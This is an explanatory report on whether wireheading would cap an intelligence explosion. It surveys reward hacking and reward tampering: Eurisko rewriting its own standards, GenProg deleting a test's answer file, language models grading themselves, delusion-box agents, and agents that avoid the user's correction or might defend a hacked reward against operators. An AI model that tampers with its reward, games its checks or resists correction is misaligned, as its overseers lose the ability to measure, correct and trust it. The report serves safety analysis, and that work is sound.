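# Does wireheading limit an intelligence explosion?

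## Intelligence explosion, wireheading and the claim that one limits the other

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that their ability grows ever faster and far exceeds human ability. Wireheading is when an agent supplies its own reward directly, as a laboratory animal does when it presses a lever that sends current into its brain. Some writers think that wireheading would prevent an intelligence explosion. They argue that a machine clever enough to redesign itself is also clever enough to supply its own reward, and would then have no reason to become cleverer. In this report, their reasoning is called the ceiling argument.

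Suppose a company runs a software agent that repairs bugs and earns one point for each repair. At ten repairs a day, it earns 300 points in a 30-day month. If it instead spent the first week rewriting its own search routines to work twice as fast, it would make twenty repairs a day for the remaining 23 days and earn 460 points. It could also open the file in which the company keeps the score and, within a minute, type in the largest number the file can hold.

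In an intelligence explosion, an agent repeatedly rewrites itself, and each rewrite makes it more capable of carrying out the next. The argument that wireheading limits this process assumes that the agent acts to maximize its score and that it can edit the file where the score is stored. If both assumptions hold, the agent can gain more points by entering a number in the file than by doing its task or improving itself. Most of the dispute is about whether they hold and what the agent would do after changing its score.

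### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most later discussions date to 1965. He had sketched the same idea in a 1959 lecture at IBM. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, describes the same idea as a series of generations in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent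 one.

Good's argument moves from what the machine *could* do to what *would* then happen. His premises concern ability, and none of them gives the machine a reason to design anything. A natural reply is that its owners would simply tell it to. But an instruction has to get into the machine's behaviour somehow, and if it does so through a reward, the score file is a problem again. The ceiling argument attacks Good at this step. It can grant him everything he says about ability. (Whether each generation improves on the last by enough to keep growth accelerating is a separate matter, and it depends on the returns to research.)

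### Where the word "wirehead" comes from

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats with an electrode in certain areas of the brain would repeatedly press a lever to receive current. The science-fiction writer Larry Niven applied the idea to people in his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), about the death of a man with a wire in his pleasure centre. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, credits Niven with the word "wirehead", but its exact date is uncertain. An anonymous poster in the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* says Niven first used the word in a later novel, *The Ringworld Engineers*, and traces it to William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959).

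Eliezer Yudkowsky's design study for AI that benefits people, written for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), defines a "wirehead AI" in its glossary as one that has replaced its goal with an indicator of success. The same entry defines a "wirehead fallacy" as the idea that any sufficiently intelligent entity necessarily values pleasure above all else. So in this early use of the word in AI, Yudkowsky also rejected something very close to the ceiling argument's main premise.

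Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, finds the comparison with the rat precise for agents that learn from reward. The agent's action corresponds to pressing the bar, and the rise in observed reward corresponds to the current in the wire. Agents without a reward signal have nothing that corresponds to the wire, and Hibbard sees no comparably precise analogy for them. Other writers use "wireheading" much more loosely. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, for example, counts counterfeiters and students who bribe their teachers as human wireheads, because they too pursue the measure directly without doing the work it is meant to reflect.

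### Reward, utility and a robot that maximises blue

Hibbard's restriction depends on what a reward signal is. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, the reward, and a training program adjusts the agent so that actions that came before high rewards become more likely. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models this way, using a typical procedure. In each round, the model writes an answer and receives a reward r. The training program subtracts b, a running average of earlier rewards, and shifts the model's parameters in proportion to r − b, so answers that score above the average become more likely and those that score below it become less likely. One run took 500 rounds. The quality of an answer affects training only through r, so the training program cannot detect when r is wrong.

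The number r is the reward signal. The rule that produces it is the reward function, for example a program that runs some tests and returns the share that passed. A utility function ranks states of the world, and an agent uses that ranking to judge its plans. Yampolskiy, like many people, uses "reward function" and "utility function" as synonyms, but the example of a simple robot shows why it helps to distinguish them.

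Suppose engineers want a robot to maximise the number of blue objects around it. They could give it a utility function that counts the blue objects in its model of its surroundings. The robot then picks the plan that it expects to lead to the highest count, which might be to paint fences blue. If someone offers it a blue screen to hold in front of its camera, it gains nothing by accepting, because its model predicts that the number of blue objects will stay the same.

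Or they could give it a reward signal equal to the number of blue pixels in its camera image. The screen is ideal for a robot that plans to maximise this signal, because it turns the whole image blue at once and no amount of fence-painting could produce a higher reward.

The fence-painting robot chooses the policy π (its rule for acting) that maximises E[U(s) | π], the utility it expects from the resulting state of the world s. The pixel-counting robot maximises E[r | π], where r is whatever number it receives. The world affects r through a lens, a cable and some code that counts pixels, all of which the robot can change. The fence-painting robot instead uses its present U to evaluate every plan it considers, including a plan to replace U with something easier to satisfy.

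Whether a robot wireheads depends on whether the quantity it maximises concerns fences or pixels, so a utility function is not automatically safer than a reward signal. Engineers could write a utility function about the state of the camera, and a robot that had one would hold up the screen without malfunctioning. Training with a reward doesn't settle which sort of robot results either. The training program uses r to shape behaviour, but researchers have to find out by experiment what the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything consistently.

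### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking, the broadest term, means scoring highly by exploiting a flaw in how success is measured, without doing what the designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to loop through three targets endlessly instead of finishing the race. It did this without altering the scoring system, which worked as designed but rewarded the wrong behavior.

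Reward tampering is reward hacking that changes the reward signal, the code that computes it or the information that code reads. GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolving patches, was once given a test that compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. It evolved a patch that deleted the file, and the program passed the test. The blue screen is also reward tampering, because it changes what the pixel counter reads.

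Wireheading is the narrowest case, in which the agent supplies its own reward. The pixel-counting robot would do this if it rewrote its counter to return an enormous number whatever the camera recorded. Africa and Ting built a version of this in which language models answered a question and then graded their own answer between 0 and 1. In one condition, that grade was the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B had to summarise news articles in one sentence under this condition, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. When an outside scorer set the reward, both figures were about 0.20.

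The reward doesn't explain all of that gap. When the model graded itself but the grade had no effect on its reward, it still overrated its summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade affected its reward. Ordinary overconfidence seems to account for a good part of the inflation on this task. The experiment also gave the model an easy way to raise its reward, since writing a high grade takes no ingenuity. The result therefore tells us much more about what training does once such a method is available than about whether a system would look for one.

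The meaning of "wireheading" varies between papers. Africa and Ting apply it to any manipulation of the measurement process, which would include GenProg's deleted file and the blue screen. The narrow sense is closer to the rat example, and the ceiling argument depends on it, because an agent that merely exploits a badly designed score may still have to work hard for each point.

### What "human level" can mean

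People usually describe the level at which an intelligence explosion might stop by comparing it with human ability. "Human level" can refer to a single task. Good remarked that machines had the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, while people had it in imagination. The term can also refer to a whole profession, which for a software engineer includes working out what the customer needs and deciding which problem to tackle first. Or it can refer to all cognitive work, at the standard of people skilled in each kind. Superintelligence would go further and greatly exceed the best human minds in nearly all fields. Yudkowsky reports a suggestion that "superintelligence" should mean a hundred or a thousand times human computing or cognitive capacity, though computing capacity alone doesn't determine how well a machine does any particular job.

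An intelligence explosion does not obviously require all of this. It requires great ability in one profession, AI research, and a system could have that while being a mediocre lawyer. Wireheading may require much less still. The bug-repairing agent needs to know where the score file is and have permission to write to it, and both depend on how the company set up its computers. A system could therefore become able to reach its reward long before it matches people in general, as at least one program did.

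### A strong limit and a weak one

That program was Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began developing in the late 1970s. It used rules of thumb to make discoveries in several fields, and it could write new rules and revise old ones. It is therefore an early example of a self-improvement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes changes to itself or its successor, an evaluator judges them, and the accepted changes stay.

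Lenat liked to leave Eurisko running overnight, and he often found it doing nothing in the morning. In an explanation quoted by Yampolskiy, he says Eurisko had modified its own rules of judgement so that making no errors counted for as much as making new discoveries, and a program that does nothing makes no errors. Another time, a new rule climbed almost to the maximum rating of 999. Lenat says, in a passage quoted by Yudkowsky, that his team admired the rule until they found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. They dealt with this by moving a small amount of code to a level that the rest of the system could not modify.

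These two episodes correspond to two different ways in which wireheading and its relatives might limit an intelligence explosion.

Under the strong limit, a system stops wanting to improve because it can satisfy its own standard without improving. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach put this in a tweet as the "Lebowski theorem": no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes the tweet as tongue-in-cheek, but some people hold the view seriously. Yampolskiy reports a belief that any system able to understand and change itself would get its reward directly and lose all drive to do anything useful. He regards wireheading in self-improving systems above a certain capacity as an unsolved problem.

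The rule in Lenat's Eurisko that took credit for other rules' work illustrates the weak limit, in which a system keeps changing itself but something games the measure that guides its improvement. The evaluator then accepts changes that score well instead of changes that help, so measured ability grows faster than real ability. This requires neither a desire for reward nor much intelligence. The rule had no desires and spread because Eurisko favoured highly rated rules. The same thing can happen in any loop that keeps whatever scores best.

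The two limits also differ in how much developers can do about them. Developers can repair an evaluator, as Lenat did, so the weak limit might only delay an intelligence explosion. The length of the delay would depend on how hard good evaluators are to build, and it could be long if more capable systems find flaws faster than people can fix them. The strong limit is supposed to get worse as systems become more intelligent, because a cleverer system can reach its reward more easily whatever protections its developers add.

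But the strong limit also requires the system to stay idle after it has reached its reward, and Eurisko provides little evidence about that because Lenat could restart it. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *what is wireheading*, a wireheaded AI might stop doing anything, which would be harmless, but a powerful one might instead act to prevent anyone from interrupting it. More intelligence would still be useful to an AI trying to do that.

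## The argument that self-stimulation caps intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It keeps improving itself to make more of them, and eventually turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents Joscha Bach's 2018 tweet as a reply to this story. The argument is that turning a planet into factories is slow and difficult, and a machine clever enough to do it could instead rewrite itself to remove the goal. It would then live like the hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*, who does as little as he can.

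The same post quotes an older version of the joke, from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971). A textbook in the novel describes a "law of least resistance" for computers, under which a dim machine obeys its instructions but a smart one first works out whether it would be easier to do the task or to get out of it. Some of Lem's machines pretend to be stupid so that people will leave them in peace. They have lost none of their intelligence, so it would be wrong to conclude from their idleness that machines can't get any cleverer.

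Bach returned to the idea in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk he gave in December 2018. His example is a monk who meditates for 20 years until he can generate all the pleasure he wants in his own mind, and who decides that having children would be too much work. Bach worries that an AI might likewise learn to generate its own reward. Developers could perhaps protect the reward with cryptography, but he isn't sure this would work once the AI could alter its own hardware.

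The monk's shortcut took him 20 years, so hacking one's own reward can be hard. Bach claims in his tweet only that a system won't bother with a task *harder* than hacking its reward. If the hack is hard, plenty of other work is easier, and some of that work might make the system more intelligent. So we can't tell from the theorem alone how intelligent a system gets before it stops.

### Manheim's safety valve

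The tweet is about an AI that is already superintelligent. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, used the tweet to argue that developers might never build one. He thinks an unsafe AI is far more likely to tamper with its reward than to find a roundabout way of changing the world to increase it. Once the AI is clever enough to tamper, becoming cleverer would be a waste of time. A hackable reward would therefore act as a mild safety valve, and machine learning would plausibly reach human level only if developers made the reward too hard to hack.

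One critic objected that a superintelligent AI would defend its hacked reward against its operators, perhaps by taking over the universe. Manheim answered that a system becomes superintelligent through training, so it must first pass through many lower levels of ability, and at any of them it might find a way to hack its reward. He was not sure that developers who hadn't designed for safety could get a system to the point where it was more likely to gain intelligence than to find the easiest hack. This answer makes his version of the argument much stronger than the tweet. An AI that can overpower its operators is a serious problem for Bach's theorem, but if Manheim is right, training stalls before anyone has such an AI.

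Manheim concluded that moderate progress in AI safety could be worse than very little. If researchers make rewards somewhat harder to tamper with, systems that would have stalled can keep growing, and they may become dangerous before anyone knows how to give them good goals. He marked this as the most speculative part of his argument, and he was only moderately confident in the argument as a whole.

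Others have had the same idea independently. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* presents a version that was raised as a question on a forum before the writer had come across Manheim's argument. It predicts that advanced AIs would most often fail by "bricking" themselves, as a phone does when a bad update leaves it unresponsive. Developers could add safeguards to get past that point, but these would become weaker as the agent became more intelligent, and it would brick itself as soon as it broke through them.

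A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment* leans towards the related view that developers may have to solve much of the problem of reward hacking before extreme capabilities become possible. The commenter cites OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both released in 2025. The commenter finds this view hopeful because developers who wanted more capable systems would have to invent tools that also help make them safe. Manheim feared that much the same fixes would remove a safeguard.

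### The five premises

The argument needs five premises:

1. The system is moved by a reward that it could alter.
2. Greater ability makes altering the reward easier.
3. At some level of ability, altering the reward costs less than any further task, including self-improvement.
4. Once it has altered the reward, the system has no use for more ability.
5. No other system carries on in its place.

If all five premises are true, intelligence stops growing. Premise 1 excludes the robot that paints fences blue, since it gains nothing by altering a reward. It may also exclude many systems that developers train with rewards, because such systems could end up pursuing something other than reward.

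Yampolskiy gives some of the best reasons for premise 2. He thinks that hiding the reward function, or building it into hardware, would probably work for systems below human level, but a superintelligent system might break the protection, get a third party to break it, or pressure the designers who installed it. Tomasik (2014) suggests that some agents may avoid wireheading because they are not smart enough to know how to do it, and others because they are smart enough to see that it would defeat their present goals. In that case, tampering would still get easier as ability rises, but agents might be tempted only in some middle range, and one that got through that range could keep growing. Tomasik calls this speculative. Whether a smart agent would refuse depends on what it maximises, and several authors have tried to prove results about this.

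*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) supports part of premise 4. It warns that an agent that begins hacking its reward function and finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". But the agent might still need intelligence to keep hacking.

Premise 5 is about everyone else. One idle machine doesn't end an intelligence explosion if a competitor's machine is still growing, or if its own developers can repair it and try again. (Some people stretch the argument to whole civilisations and use it to explain why we see no sign of any in space, which requires every one of them to stop.)

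### Where growth would stop

Premise 3 compares the effort of hacking the reward with the effort of the next self-improvement. An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a system with ability c needs 1,000/c hours to hack its reward, so the hack gets quicker as the system gets more capable. The next self-improvement takes 10 hours whatever the system's ability, and the system always takes the shorter step.

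At c = 20 the hack would take 50 hours, so the system improves itself instead. At c = 100 the hack and the self-improvement step both take 10 hours. Above c = 100 the hack is faster, so the system chooses it and stops improving. If the developers make the reward ten times harder to reach, the hack takes 10,000/c hours, and the system keeps improving until c = 1,000.

| Ability c | Hours to hack the reward | Hours to hack the better-protected reward | Hours for the next self-improvement |
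|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

In general, if the hack takes K/c hours and an improvement takes s hours, growth stops at c = K/s. If skilled people scored 500 on this scale, the weakly protected reward would stop the system well below human level, and the better-protected one at twice human level. The ceiling depends on how well developers protect the reward, so it need not be near human level.

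Manheim expected systems with easily hacked rewards to stall before they reached human level. But he thought that breaking even the best protection would take no more than "mild" superintelligence. His reason was that people can easily build a system they can't break themselves, but find it very hard to build one that nobody else can break. On that estimate, a well-protected system could pass human level before it stalled.

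The example also favours the ceiling by assuming that the hack gets quicker with ability while self-improvement always takes 10 hours. Good's main point was that a more intelligent machine is better at designing machines, so self-improvement should get quicker too. Suppose the next improvement takes 400/c hours and the hack takes 1,000/c hours, as before. The hack then takes two and a half times as long as the next improvement at every level of ability, and the system never stops growing. For there to be a ceiling, hacking has to get easier faster than self-improvement does, and Manheim's argument gives no particular reason to expect that. A reward kept in an ordinary file might well meet this condition, but it is much less obvious that a reward would if defenders keep making it harder to reach.

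A system that looked further ahead might stop improving itself sooner. Suppose each improvement again takes 10 hours and doubles the system's ability. At c = 80, the hack takes 12.5 hours. Improving first would take 16.25 hours in total, 10 for the improvement and 6.25 for the hack. A system that cared only about reaching its reward quickly would therefore hack it immediately, even though self-improvement is the shorter next step. With these numbers, it stops improving at c = 50 instead of 100, and it makes its earlier improvements only because they bring the reward closer.

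A system may get stuck without making this calculation. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports an experiment with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in which agents could take an action that tampered with their reward. The best strategy was to tamper once or twice in each attempt and still solve the task, but the agents failed to learn the task. They stalled in training even though further learning would have earned them more reward. This is useful evidence for Manheim, but weaker evidence for Bach's picture of a machine that compares its options and correctly picks the easy one.

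Agents with a shortcut to reward don't always get stuck. The paper compares its tampering action to a television in another experiment. Agents could control the television, and doing so gave them reward without helping with their task, but they sometimes still learned to earn the task's own reward.

### Eurisko's idle nights

When Yampolskiy surveyed wireheading by machines, he found very few examples, and his two historical ones came from Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko. Eurisko could spoil its own standards because of how it stored them. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes each of the program's concepts as a box with slots. One slot, called Worth, held a number for the concept's value. In 1981 Lenat had Eurisko design fleets for Traveller, a game about space warfare. Energy guns started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after simulated battles showed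 how easily armour could protect ships against them.

Lenat stored Eurisko's rules of thumb in the same kind of data structure as its assessments of guns, so the program could revise both. This allowed the change to its standards that made a night of doing nothing count as a success.

Eurisko stopped even though it had nothing like general human ability, as one would expect of a system with an unprotected standard. To that extent it supports the ceiling argument. But it stopped because varying its concepts and rules, and keeping the ones its current standards favoured, eventually produced a standard that inactivity could satisfy. It didn't compare the effort of making discoveries with the effort of doing nothing.

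The same program, Eurisko, won the national Traveller tournament that year after about 10,000 simulated battles. Lenat read its results each morning, encouraged the promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Because a person was correcting the program daily, a failure could waste as little as one night's computing.

Johnson also describes a plateau that had nothing to do with reward. Lenat's earlier program AM explored mathematics, starting from 115 concepts in set theory, and it rediscovered arithmetic and prime numbers. After its first 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat realised that its rules of thumb, which he had written for sets, worked badly for numbers. A program may therefore stop making progress just because it has run out of good methods.

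Lenat's remedy was to let the next program, Eurisko, experiment with its own rules. This helped Eurisko keep learning in new fields but also let it corrupt its own standards. Yampolskiy notes a similar trade-off for future systems, in which an agent that can't access its reward function may be less capable than one that can. If he is right, developers can't block that access and expect self-improvement to continue at the same pace.

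### Easier goals and missing self-models

Yampolskiy suggests why a much more intelligent system might deliberately lower its standards, as Eurisko did by accident. An agent that fully understood its own design might realise that, whatever its particular goal, its general purpose is to fulfil goals. It could then replace its difficult goal with an easy one and fulfil that.

Whether this would work depends on how the designers programmed the agent to use its goal. Suppose the bug-repairing agent reads its goal from a file and is programmed to achieve whatever goal the file contains. It could replace "repair every bug" with "leave every bug alone" and succeed completely. But if its program instead ranks plans by how many bugs they would repair, it would reject this change because fewer bugs would be repaired, much as the fence-painting robot rejects the blue screen. The agent could understand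 that it exists to fulfil goals and still have no reason to change the one it has. Yampolskiy offers the idea only as a possibility, and it does seem possible for an agent that reads its goal from a file.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper about the dangers of an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) concede something close to the ceiling argument's conclusion. In a footnote, they set aside the reinforcement-learning agents of their day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward. They write that such an agent may wirehead and "may not be able to become superintelligent".

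Muehlhauser and Helm give a different reason from Manheim's. Their agent doesn't model itself, so it can't protect or improve its own hardware. The system in Manheim's argument could improve itself but has no motive to. An agent without a model of itself would also have trouble planning an attack on the machinery that produces its reward, though it could still find one by trial and error. If developers gave it such a model, Muehlhauser and Helm's obstacle would disappear, and Manheim's might begin to apply.

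Their concession also covers only one kind of AI. They expected advanced systems to have utility functions that assign value to states of the world, and they thought an intelligence explosion was a serious danger with such systems.

### Using the limit as a fuse

If hacking its reward would stop an AI, developers might be able to choose the level of intelligence at which it stops. Alexey Turchin, a writer on global risks, proposed that they protect the reward with a problem of known difficulty, such as breaking a code or creating nanotechnology. An AI that became intelligent enough would solve the problem, take its reward and shut itself down. Turchin called this a fuse against uncontrolled self-improvement. He added that the AI might do useful work in cryptography or nanotechnology while trying to solve the problem.

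The weakness is that the developers have to know the threshold before anyone has built a system that reaches it. In the example above, they would choose K so that growth stops at a safe value of c. To do that, they would need to know what level of ability is dangerous, how quickly a system at that level could reach its reward, and how long its next improvement would take.

Knowing how hard a code is to break is of limited help, because the AI doesn't have to break it. It could use Bach's soldering iron, or talk someone into handing over the key. If the fuse blew early for such a reason, the developers would only lose a useful machine. It would be much worse if the fuse failed to blow in time. A system that was mediocre at cryptography but extremely good at manipulating people could become dangerous with the fuse intact. A sufficiently hard code would also give the AI a motive to acquire a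 lot of computing power.

The size of each improvement matters too. With the original numbers, growth should stop at 100. But if every improvement multiplies ability by eight, a system that starts at 1 goes to 8 and then to 64. At 64 the hack would take almost 16 hours and another improvement only 10, so the system improves itself again and reaches 512, more than five times the level at which the designers meant it to stop.

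Turchin's fuse works only on an AI that wants its reward and does nothing more once it has it, whereas an electrical fuse cuts the current in any appliance. An AI that instead defended its reward would do so with a level of ability its designers had hoped to prevent.

Some later proposals also rely on an AI that is easy to satisfy, but don't try to shut it down. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively suggests that if reward hacking in training is going to give an AI unintended motives, developers should steer it towards harmless reward-seeking that they can satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider satisfying such preferences as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously, provided this doesn't make it less useful or substantially risk giving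 it more ambitious bad goals.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, hopes that a satisfied AI would hack less once it was in use. It might then be more useful for work that people find hard to check, such as research on AI safety. This has not yet been shown in practice. But such an AI would have all the reward it wants and still use its abilities, so people could still put it to work on designing its successor.

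## When a rational agent would tamper with its own reward

Turchin's fuse, Redwood's easily satisfied AI and the first premise of the ceiling argument all depend on a system that wants its reward. The argument's second premise is that greater ability makes the reward easier to alter. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a definition that helps distinguish the two premises. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase the reward it observes. Greater ability helps only with the first condition, so an agent that could easily rewrite its reward function will still leave it alone if it has nothing to gain from the change.

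Since 2008, several researchers have worked out in theory which agents would gain from tampering with their own reward. Most of the agents they study plan perfectly, so when one leaves its reward alone, it can't be because it failed to see how to tamper with it.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that can alter an agent's observations before they reach the agent. At each step the agent takes an ordinary action and also writes a program that the box applies to the incoming observation. The starting program changes nothing, but the agent can replace it with one that ignores the world and outputs whatever the agent would like to see.

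They gave the box to four variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfectly intelligent learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected value. No computer could run it. The variants are equally intelligent and differ only in what they value and how they weight different times in the future.

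The reward-seeking agent receives a number between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it programs the box to make that number 1. It has to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to this, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work in a world with a box. Using the box is worth at least P. Refusing to use it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if honest work would earn the maximum in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is two thirds if honest work earns 0.5, and about 91% if it earns 0.9.

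The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose honest work would take ten steps, but a box might let the agent fake the right observations in three. If the agent thinks the box will work with probability P, faking is worth P/8 and honest work is worth 1/1,024. The agent therefore cheats if P is above 1/128, which is less than 1%.

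The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each observation it predicts correctly. It tells the box to output something monotonous and predicts that. The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, and it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. It is the only one of the four that doesn't keep using the box. (Ring and Orseau argue this for a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.)

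Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeking agent's goal entirely by its observations, so the agent is much more like the robot that counts blue pixels than the robot that paints fences blue. Their result supports premise 1 for agents that value something about their own inputs. Since the knowledge-seeking agent is just as intelligent as the others, the result also shows that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent want to tamper.

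Aslanides (2016) demonstrated reward tampering in *AIXIJS*, a program that runs simplified versions of AIXI in a web browser. The agent searches a maze for a tile that dispenses rewards. A blue tile elsewhere in the maze alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with a reward of about 10¹⁶, roughly the largest integer the programming language handles safely. The agent planned six steps ahead, so it looked for the dispenser as usual until the blue tile came within six steps, then went straight to it. After that, every action gave the maximum reward, and the agent no longer had a reason to do anything useful.

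An agent that could plan further ahead would have turned towards the blue tile from further away, which is a small example of premise 2. But Aslanides designed the maze to illustrate the problem and put the tile where an agent could walk onto it, so the demonstration can't show how hard the equivalent would be to reach in a well-defended system.

### Scoring the future by the present goal

The agents in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) have even more freedom. At each step, an agent takes an action and also chooses the utility function it will have from the next step on. One example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward after each one. Because of a bug in the interface, typing a certain command changes the program's utility function to one that always returns 1.

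Whether the program should type the command depends on which utility function it uses to score the future. Write u₁ for its present utility function, u₂ for the one it will have after this step, and so on. Write h₁ for everything that has happened by the end of this step and h₂ for everything by the end of the next. A discount factor γ, below 1, makes later utility count for less. The paper compares three agents:

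- The hedonistic agent maximises E[u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …]. It scores each step by the utility function it will have by then.
- The ignorant agent maximises E[u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …]. It uses its present utility function throughout, but it forecasts the future as if it would go on choosing actions as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- The realistic agent maximises the same sum as the ignorant one, but it forecasts the actions that its changed self would really take.

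An example with invented numbers shows how much these agents differ. Let γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose the program earns an average of 0.6 a step by playing properly. When it makes its next move, it can either keep its goal or change it to "return 1". Every action has the same utility under the new goal, so suppose a program that switches types gibberish from then on and earns nothing by its original goal.

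| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Change it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keep it |

The hedonistic agent gives the maximum score to a future of meaningless moves. The realistic agent expects one decent move, worth 0.6, followed by moves worth nothing. The ignorant agent doesn't realise that the change will affect how it plays, so it is indifferent to making the change and might do so by accident.

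Everitt and colleagues prove the general version of each result. For the hedonistic agent, switching to a function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan whether or not it includes modifying the agent. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also chooses the best actions according to u₁ in the situations it actually reaches. They admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly a tautology, since they defined this agent as the one that maximises what u₁ measures. The theorem is still useful because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily, whereas Hibbard had earlier shown only that at least one optimal policy makes no changes.

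The realistic agent can still improve itself. It won't adopt a worse policy, but it can rewrite its code to make the same choices faster. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, works on a similar principle. It may rewrite any part of itself, including its utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its current utility function. If developers could build such an agent, it would have a reason to grow and no reason to swap its goal for an easier one, contrary to the ceiling argument.

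Two of this theorem's assumptions are demanding: that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do to it, and that neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on which modifications it has made.

The theorem also doesn't rule out the chess program tampering with its reward signal, as Everitt and colleagues point out in a footnote. The program's original utility function u₁ is the last reward it received. As a realistic agent, it would refuse to change u₁, but it could still hack the chess software to send a reward of 1 after every move. This hack would leave its goal intact, because u₁ depends only on the reward it receives.

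### Changing the function and changing what it reads

Some of the same researchers treated the two routes as separate problems in a later paper on reward tampering. An agent tampers with its reward *function* if it changes the code that computes the reward or interferes with the feedback that trains that code. It tampers with the function's *input* if it changes the information the function receives about the world. The pixel-counting robot would tamper with the function by rewriting its counter, and it tampers with the input when it holds up a blue screen.

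Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the reward function using a small grid world containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits the square where the user stands, the user corrects the function. On two other squares, the agent can itself switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1.

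An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, and foresees how a new function would change its behaviour, avoids both the switches and the user and spends the whole episode collecting rocks. This is the realistic agent again, but here its stable goal is a problem because the goal is wrong and the agent avoids correction.

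The paper also describes an agent that uses its current reward function but plans as though that function would govern all its later actions. It has no reason to seek out or avoid the user, so it gets corrected along the way and collects diamonds. The ignorant agent has much the same blind spot, which could lead it to damage itself, but here the blind spot lets the designers fix their mistake.

Everitt and colleagues claim that these designs would keep working however capable the agent became, because the designs remove the incentive to tamper. If that is right, premise 2 can be true and have no consequences, since a more capable agent would find tampering easier but still not do it.

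Their claim assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, carries no information about how the world will behave, and scores states of the world without regard to what the function itself will later become. They accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in practice. For instance, if other people or machines can read the agent's reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI whose utility function others can at least partly observe might change it to bargain better, to make promises or threats, or to resist blackmail. These are exceptions to the idea that rational agents preserve their goals, but they give the ceiling argument little support. An agent that changes its goal to win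 a negotiation is still trying to achieve something in the world, and more intelligence would help it do so.

### Goals about the world

Tampering with inputs calls for a different remedy. Most proposals give the agent a goal that a false input doesn't satisfy. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, described a chess machine that values the total number of games it will win over its future. It keeps a count of its wins in memory and could add to that count without playing. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro says the machine would imagine a version of itself that did this and see that this version would win fewer games, because it would spend its time adding to the count. The machine would therefore work hard to avoid becoming that version.

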